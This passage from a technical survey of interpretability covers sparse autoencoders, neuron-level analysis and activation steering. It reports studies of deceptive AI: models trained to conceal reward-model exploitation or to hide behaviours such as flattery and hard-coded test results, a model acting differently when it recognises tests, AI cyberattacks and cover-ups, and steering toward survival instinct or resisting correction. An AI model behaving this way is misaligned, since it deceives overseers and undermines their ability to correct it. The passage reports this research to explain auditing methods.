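As a potentially simpler solution, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic tried training networks without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that neurons still had several meanings, even when only one could be active at a time. The paper explains why with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The input always contains one of four equally common features, and each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the network predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens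 the rest of the time, so its average error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

### The autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network as it is and learns to describe its activations. It takes an activation vector *h* and works in two steps:

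1. The encoder turns *h* into a longer list of coefficients, *z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *c*), where *E* and *c* are learned weights and biases. Each coefficient says how strongly one feature is present.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as *ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*. Each column of *D*, the dictionary, is the direction of one feature, and *b* is a fixed starting point.

Training runs the original network on a large body of text, records its activations and adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

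‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*_m)

Training needs no labels and minimises a loss with two parts. The first is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and *λ* sets how strongly.

For a tiny example, let *h* = (3, 4), *b* = 0 and *λ* = 1, and let the dictionary have three directions:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1), *d*₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

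The decoder can rebuild *h* exactly as 3*d*₁ + 4*d*₂, which gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. It can also rebuild *h* as 5*d*₃, which gives a penalty of only 5, so training favours the description with one feature. All three directions have length 1. Without some limit on length, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

### TopK and JumpReLU

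The L1 penalty also causes the autoencoder to learn coefficients that underestimate how strongly each feature is present. In the example, reducing the coefficient of *d*₃ from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by 0.5.

The ReLU encoder has a similar problem. Suppose the dot products of *h* with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. Adding a bias of −4 to each and applying the ReLU sets the two smaller ones to zero, but also cuts the largest from 5 to 1.

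Two popular variants separate the choice of features from their strengths:

- **TopK** keeps the *K* highest scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With *K* = 1, the example gives 0, 0 and 5. It needs no L1 penalty, and researchers can choose exactly how many features to use.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each feature and keeps any score above it unchanged. With thresholds of 4.5, the example again gives 0, 0 and 5. The number of active features can vary, so a complicated passage can use more of them than a simple one.

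TopK gives every token the same number of features, however simple or complicated the text. A later version, BatchTopK, avoids this by sharing a total budget among many tokens. The choice of *K* can also affect results greatly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with *K* = 20 but only 23.4% with *K* = 50. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check their choice of *K* this way.

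### Older sparse coding

The mathematical problem is decades older than its use on language models. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain's visual cortex represents an image with a few active elements from a large set. Their method learned such a set from photographs. Machine-learning researchers then developed faster algorithms for this problem, which they called sparse dictionary learning, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied it to a language model.

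Bricken and colleagues tried several of the older algorithms before choosing a sparse autoencoder. They chose it because it could learn from billions of examples, and because they worried that a more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the network itself could not access.

The interpretability programme supplied the reason for using sparse autoencoders on language models at scale, though it did not invent them. Olah co-wrote the 2020 claims about circuits, the work on superposition and Anthropic's main papers on sparse autoencoders.

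### From small models to Claude and GPT-4

Two teams published convincing results in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million weights. They mainly used activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics chip.

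Two language models were used to measure how understandable each feature was. GPT-4 read text that activated the feature and described what the passages had in common, and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. A feature for the letter W and words starting with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, the features scored well above those from older methods in the early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

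Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The resulting dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which shows that the model used this information. No single neuron had the same function. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with that of the first at 0.91.

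It was unclear whether this would work on a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, security flaws in code and deception. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and also in images, although the autoencoders had learned only from text. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Larger dictionaries contained many dead features, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

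| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The last step made the dictionary eight times larger but produced only about four times as many working features. Weeks later, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a TopK dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, using methods that left far fewer features dead.

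Most researchers can't study the activations of Claude or GPT-4, so open dictionaries made the technique much more widely available. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) contains more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Llama Scope, also from 2024, provides 256 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights and includes tools for studying circuits as well as features.

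### From features to circuits

A dictionary lists the features present at one point in a network but doesn't show how the network computed them, so researchers use transcoders to study the computation. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but learns to predict a block's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. Researchers can then replace the block's neurons with the transcoder's features and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones.

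Anthropic used this idea in 2025 to draw attribution graphs, each of which shows the main chains of features behind a single answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The researchers found that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

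### What a dictionary leaves out

No dictionary reproduces the activations completely. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller Pythia model with the reconstruction, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning it became as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely options instead of 25. For GPT-4, the OpenAI researchers estimated that the same replacement lowered performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in Claude's activations unexplained.

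Researchers can keep this error from spoiling an experiment. If they want to change a feature, they add only the change to the original activations:

*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z*′ contains the edited coefficients. The unexplained part of *h* stays in place, so the model keeps working normally, but researchers still don't know what that part does. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to prove that a model will never deceive people, because the deception could be in the unexplained part.

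The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three narrower features in a larger dictionary. The split might be harmless, like replacing "dog" with the names of breeds, but it means that no one size gives the complete list of features.

Absorption is more troublesome. A dictionary might have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both apply to "short", so the autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by including the first-letter information in the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The model still represents the first letter, but someone who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that it didn't.

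The numerical example above has the same weakness. If the network used *d*₁ and *d*₂ as two separate features that often occurred together, training would still favour *d*₃, because the objective rewards short descriptions, which may not match how the network divides up its information.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same activations from a Llama model, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier found that reconstruction became steadily worse as they strengthened the sparsity penalty, with no point at which one setting was clearly right. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

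Plausible features can also come from networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that common interpretability scores were similar for trained and random networks in several settings. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless researchers compare it with the score for a random network.

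Experiments that change a feature give better evidence, but they can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which an edit changed a model's answer as expected. The edit combined two directions. One matched the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit had therefore changed the answer through a pathway the model did not ordinarily use.

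### Doubts about superposition

If individual neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought, there is much less reason to use dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues rated how easy the neurons in their small model were to understand, on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. But Cammarata, who counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function.

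Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, which he and Olah found in 2019. InceptionV1 appeared to store its car feature across several dog-detecting neurons so that later layers could recover it. He now says no later neuron uses that combination. He retrained the network with newer design features, and 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He thinks neurons that look polysemantic have usually spread from one meaning to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

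Other work supports parts of this argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder units. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's computation as well as what activates them. One neuron responded to questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the model more likely to write "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

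Even if single neurons can be understood, there may be too many of them to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in one model's specialised blocks, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold.

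These findings don't contradict the toy models, which show that superposition can happen but not how common it is in large networks. The findings also apply only to neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues found that its individual numbers were no easier to interpret than random directions. Researchers who want to interpret it directly still need a method for choosing which directions to examine.

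## What sparse autoencoders are used for

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help researchers find things they weren't looking for, even when the dictionary of features they learn is incomplete. They have helped people investigate misbehaving models, compare large collections of text and study models of biological data. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods usually work at least as well.

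### Searching for hidden objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective.

The successful teams' methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts meant to expose the behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model, without access to its weights or training data. The game is good evidence that access to the weights and training data helps, but it can't show how much SAEs contributed and how much the training data did.

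Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools more systematically in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

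The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which did not involve looking inside the model. With this tool, a second AI wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the audited model continued them outside its usual chat format. SAEs gave little overall benefit on any of the collection's four types of model, which differed in how the researchers had trained them.

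The SAE tool ran 50 general questions through the audited model and reported the most active features at each token. Another language model then removed reports whose features had no common theme. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the reports included features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in ordinary language, led to success in 14 runs, and two of the prompting tools did so in 15.

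Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE reports included a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The poor result is therefore partly due to the agent, and a more capable one might use the same features better. But Sheshadri and colleagues had trained one narrow behaviour into each model, which may have made their models easier to audit than one whose faults developed during ordinary training.

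An ordinary dictionary lists the features active in a model but does not show which are unusual. Wu and Che (2026) addressed this by comparing models in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. They trained one dictionary on four open models together, fitted it to a fifth, and trained a second dictionary on what the first could not reconstruct. They planted odd objectives in the fifth model, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's astronomy.

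The second dictionary ranked the planted objective first in all six runs, across two target models. An ordinary SAE, which Wu and Che trained on only one of the targets, did not rank it first. The planted objectives were much stranger than most faults an auditor would worry about, so the method may find subtle faults less easily.

### Use in laboratories and products

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after such training. One feature that became more active normally responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better. The SAE let the researchers find this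 "toxic persona" without guessing in advance that it was involved, which training a probe would have required.

Anthropic used SAEs in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They looked for features that became more active during the later stages of training, and found some that responded to fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing such features increased misbehaviour in some of the tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew a different lesson from Anthropic's work on this question, because simple steering had been more effective than the complex methods.

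By the time it audited Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was also using the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. These produce explanations that an auditor can read directly, whereas someone still has to work out what each SAE feature means. SAEs have become part of routine laboratory testing, where they now compete with newer tools.

At least one company has also used SAEs in a product. Goodfire and the Japanese internet company Rakuten announced in 2025 that probes built on SAE features were detecting personal data, such as names and addresses, in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, they trained the probes on invented messages. Goodfire reported that probes on SAE features generalised better from these to real messages than probes on raw activations did. This puts SAEs at the highest adoption level, though the evidence for their advantage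 comes from Goodfire, which supplied them.

### Exploring text and biology

An SAE can also describe a collection of documents. A language model reads each document, and the SAE turns the model's activations into a list of concepts and their strengths. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains the advantages of this method over two common ones. Asking a language model to label every document is expensive, and the results can depend on the wording of the prompt. Ordinary embeddings, which represent each document as a list of numbers, can be used to find similar documents with little computation, but they don't show what those documents have in common.

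Researchers can compare two collections of text by subtracting one's average SAE feature activations from the other's to find the concepts that differ most. In one such comparison of chatbots' answers, researchers found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. People can check this finding by reading the answers, so it doesn't much matter here whether the features match how the language model works.

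Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are also used in biology, where researchers can check the features against laboratory results and existing databases. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 neurons. Some features were active on proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, and some of those entries turned out to be incomplete.

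Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, applied SAEs to Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. One feature responded both to viral DNA that had become part of bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store to recognise later infections. Biologists already knew the two were connected, but nobody had labelled the connection for the model or the SAE.

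### Comparisons with simpler methods

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features make better inputs for a probe than raw activations do. They used 113 classification datasets and concentrated on difficult conditions, such as very few examples, incorrect labels or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets. But for a researcher who tries several ordinary methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set, adding SAE probes to the options did not reliably improve results.

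Kantamneni's group also found that SAE probes could look better than they were because of a weak comparison. Probes that combined SAE features from all the tokens in a text looked strong until the researchers let ordinary probes combine tokens too. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that another study with more positive results for SAEs had compared them with activations from the last token only. They don't think this fully explains why the two studies disagree, because the studies also used different data and classifiers.

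AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tested detection and steering on Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: containing the chosen concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scored zero if the user had asked for a pasta recipe and didn't get one.

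Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering models towards a concept or at detecting one. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their activations. One of the best detection methods was to take the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

Part of the problem was how features were chosen. A feature that is active when a text mentions a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept. Dana Arad and colleagues showed later in 2025 that selecting features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, bringing it close to methods trained on labelled examples. SAEs steer better than the first AxBench results suggested, but training a dictionary takes extra work and still has no clear advantage.

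CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tested how well different methods make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. Some of this gap may come from the choice of layer, since the two methods did not have the same layers available. The higher score came from layer 20 and the SAE score from layer 25.

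### Random dictionaries and unreliable scores

These comparisons are based on the assumption that training gives a dictionary meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this in 2026 by fixing parts of an SAE, such as its feature directions, at random values and training only the rest. The partly random dictionaries scored up to 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In tests that edited features to change a model's answers, the partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. On artificial data with known features, fully trained SAEs explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features.

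This may be because the activations are already meaningful before the SAE processes them. The texts that score highest in almost any direction may well share something that a language model can usually describe. Researchers therefore need to show that a trained dictionary finds things that a partly random one misses.

The scores themselves are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On one test, which measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.009. The smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can reliably show is then

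2.78 × √2 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035

The √2 appears because both scores vary, and 2.78 is the usual 95% limit for an estimate based on five runs. If one SAE scores 0.72 and another 0.75, the difference could be chance.

Two other tests remove the features most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on a set of probes. When they removed 500 features at a time, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test. He also trained four similar designs three times each, and on several tests a different design scored highest each time. Some of the reported improvements between versions of SAEs may therefore be noise.

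The most reliable test was based on Kantamneni's 113 datasets, so the negative probing results are harder to blame on the benchmark. However, even that test distinguished poorly between similar SAEs.

### Known and unknown concepts

Much of the disagreement is easier to understand when the uses are considered separately. For a known concept, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect it, or a direction computed from the activations to control it. An SAE learns to describe everything in the activations, so it may not have a clean feature for the concept someone needs, whereas a probe is trained on labelled examples to detect only that concept.

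Training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers must already know which concept to look for. OpenAI, for example, could have trained a probe for a toxic persona only after learning that there was one. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore see a stronger case for SAEs when one dictionary can serve many questions, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Most benchmarks test SAEs on known concepts, the task that suits them least, because researchers have to be able to score the answers. AuditBench is a fairer test of discovery, and SAEs did not do well there either.

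A feature can also be useful without accurately showing how the model works. It can predict whether a review is positive, and changing it can make the model write more positively, even if the model never uses that feature to judge reviews. Lamsiyah and colleagues would accept a feature as part of the mechanism only after further tests, such as whether it responds correctly when a text's meaning changes but most of its words stay the same. Rakuten can find addresses in messages without such evidence, but someone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden objective needs it.

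### Nanda and Gao on the full goal

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 it reported that SAE probes were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, especially on new kinds of prompt, and said it would make SAE research a lower priority. After a broader change of strategy in December, Nanda, Smith and colleagues now want to solve problems that bear directly on making AI safe and where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and to measure their progress on concrete tasks.

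Under this approach, researchers build further on a complicated method only after it beats a simple one on a task that matters. For years researchers had improved how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and the team learned only later that this had not made SAEs better at detecting harm.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, defended the original goal in a reply the same month, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding why a model behaves as it does is a better basis for predicting its behaviour in new situations than a method that happens to work on today's models. Similarly, a programmer who understands a bug can be more confident of having fixed it than one who changed things until the error message disappeared. Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress in ambitious interpretability by how small an explanation is and how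 well the model still works when they remove everything the explanation leaves out.

His main example is work by Gao and colleagues that doesn't rely on SAEs. They had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. They could trace the entire circuit for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. The sparse models need far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the method is not yet practical for a commercial model.

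SAEs' poor results therefore count against one way of understanding a network completely, but do not settle Gao's larger claim. The practical disagreement is about time. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, a method that needs a decade of basic research will come too late to check those systems. But methods chosen because they work on present models may stop working on more capable ones, and results on Nanda's concrete tasks might not show this in advance.

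### The return to neurons

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026, suggests that interpretability researchers may have been studying the wrong thing. In his account, they first studied networks directly, then turned to learned dictionaries because the networks looked tangled. If most neurons are understandable, researchers can go back to studying networks directly and have AI agents run the experiments at a scale that was impossible in 2020.

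From preliminary checks, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job. Another 7% or so appeared to have two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The numbers depend on how much weak activations count and on what qualifies as a single job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He thinks newer tools account for much of the difference. One older tool used only the words before a neuron became active, so it didn't show that a neuron for the *Titanic* was often predicting the word "boat".

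Reactions to the essay were mixed. In an *MIT Technology Review* article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of AxBench, described it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since someone can know what most of a model's parts do without knowing how they work together.

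Better evidence has come from experiments. Arora and colleagues built a method for tracing circuits through neurons without first training a dictionary. On questions like the one about Dallas and the capital of Texas, they found small groups of neurons that handled single steps, such as going from a city to its state. Changing those neurons changed the answer. In Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that although a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, those neurons tend to represent related concepts, so a researcher can still read the fact.

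*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output, without labelled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. SAEs have the same strengths and weaknesses, but they require training a dictionary for every new model.

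Another advantage of neurons in safety work is that they are parts of the model itself, so using them leaves no reconstruction error that could hide something important. But larger models use more neurons for each token, and researchers will need some way to group them. A dictionary might still do that, and it can also describe the residual stream.

Demand for tools that look inside models is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Lindsey explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. Anthropic's interpretability team has also had to investigate incidents including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't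 put into words and on finding its causes.

Those investigations require discovery, which SAEs do best, but investigators can now also use neurons, written explanations of activations, or well-designed prompts. On the evidence so far, SAEs are likely to remain one of several ways to generate hypotheses, particularly for large text collections and scientific models. They look much less likely to keep their original role as the main route to a complete account of a network.

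## Steering a model by adding to its activations

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. The simplest way is to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts the activations in one direction while the model runs. Much of the work on steering language models began with shard theory, an ambitious programme that started in 2022 alongside the five larger ones.

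### Shard theory and the maze

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises a theory that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed while Turner was at CHAI. They argued that a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active only in certain situations. When someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, for example, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend. Those thoughts then have more influence in similar situations. Pope and Turner thought that training might shape an AI's values in a similar way.

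*The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* turned this into a plan. Researchers would learn enough about how training produces values to give a powerful language model a value of their choice, such as niceness, and then use that model to help with the rest of the alignment problem. The proposal acknowledged that its first steps already contained almost all of the original problem.

In early 2023, Turner's team looked for shards in a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. The team could predict which it would do in 83% of new mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 69%. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice, even after the team allowed for the length of the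 route. Turner had expected this from shard theory, whereas an agent that simply maximised its reward would consider only the route.

Turner defined a "cheese vector" as the network's activations with cheese in the maze minus its activations for the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations as the mouse moved made it mostly ignore the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 81% to 3%. Adding a different vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner, and both vectors could have their effects when applied together.

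Subtracting the cheese vector may have hidden the cheese from the mouse instead of weakening its goal of reaching it. Subtraction worked in other mazes only if the cheese was in about the same place, and adding the vector had almost no effect. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) also redirected the mouse by changing the activations that tracked the cheese's position. Two small funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants, paid for the project.

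### Love minus hate

Turner guessed that a similar subtraction might yield a "niceness vector" for a language model. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Their method, activation addition, has four steps.

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run each through the model and record its activations at one layer, *h*₊ and *h*₋.
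3. Subtract one from the other and multiply the difference by a number *c*, which sets the strength.
4. Run the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the result to the activations of its first few tokens, and let the model continue as usual.

If *h* is the original activation vector for a token, the new one is

*h*′ = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

Suppose the layer has three activations per token, and "Love" gives (2, 1, 0) while "Hate" gives (0, 1, −1). The difference is (2, 0, 1). If *c* is 2 and the user's prompt gives (−1, 3, 1), the model continues from (−1, 3, 1) + (4, 0, 2) = (3, 3, 3). The middle number stays the same because it is equal for "Love" and "Hate". Adding twice the "Love" activations alone would have raised it from 3 to 5, even though it doesn't distinguish the two words. In practice, the team found that "Love" without "Hate" worked less well.

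With this vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The researchers picked the most convincing of three attempts for examples like this, so their measurements are better evidence than the examples. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer made the model mention weddings more than 90% of the time, up from about 2%. The same vector hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions.

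Turner and colleagues also tested two other models on toxic language and on film reviews, where the task was to continue each review with the opposite sentiment. They measured disfluency by how improbable the text was under another language model, so a lower score is better.

| Task and model | Result without steering | Result with steering | Disfluency without | Disfluency with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
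| Toxicity score, OPT (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity score, Llama 3 (lower is better) | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Negative review made positive, OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Negative review made positive, Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Positive review made negative, OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Positive review made negative, Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

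Steering changed sentiment considerably, but the larger changes made the text much less fluent. It had only a small effect on Llama 3's toxicity. Steering was better than prompting at reducing OPT's toxicity, but OPT was poor at following instructions, and asking it to avoid toxic language raised its toxicity score to 0.200. In the AxBench tests on newer models, prompting steered better than any change to the activations.

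Finding a good vector also took trial and error. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but the same words in lowercase had little effect. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and didn't find one. They also failed to give the model a conditional instruction to write a particular phrase after the word "goose".

### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts differs in more ways than the researcher intends. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Turner was a co-author. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A accepts the change and answer B refuses it. If *a*₊ and *a*₋ are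 the activations at the two answer letters, the steering vector from *N* pairs is

*v* = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*a*₊ − *a*₋) over all the pairs

If three pairs give the differences (2.4, 0.9), (1.8, −1.1) and (1.8, 0.2), their average is (2, 0). Averaging keeps the first number, which is similar in every pair, and cancels out the second, which varies with the wording of the questions. Panickssery and colleagues added the averaged vector at every token after the user's prompt, instead of only at the first few.

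They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat. The table shows the average probability that the version with 13 billion weights gave to the answer matching each behaviour, over 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
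| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

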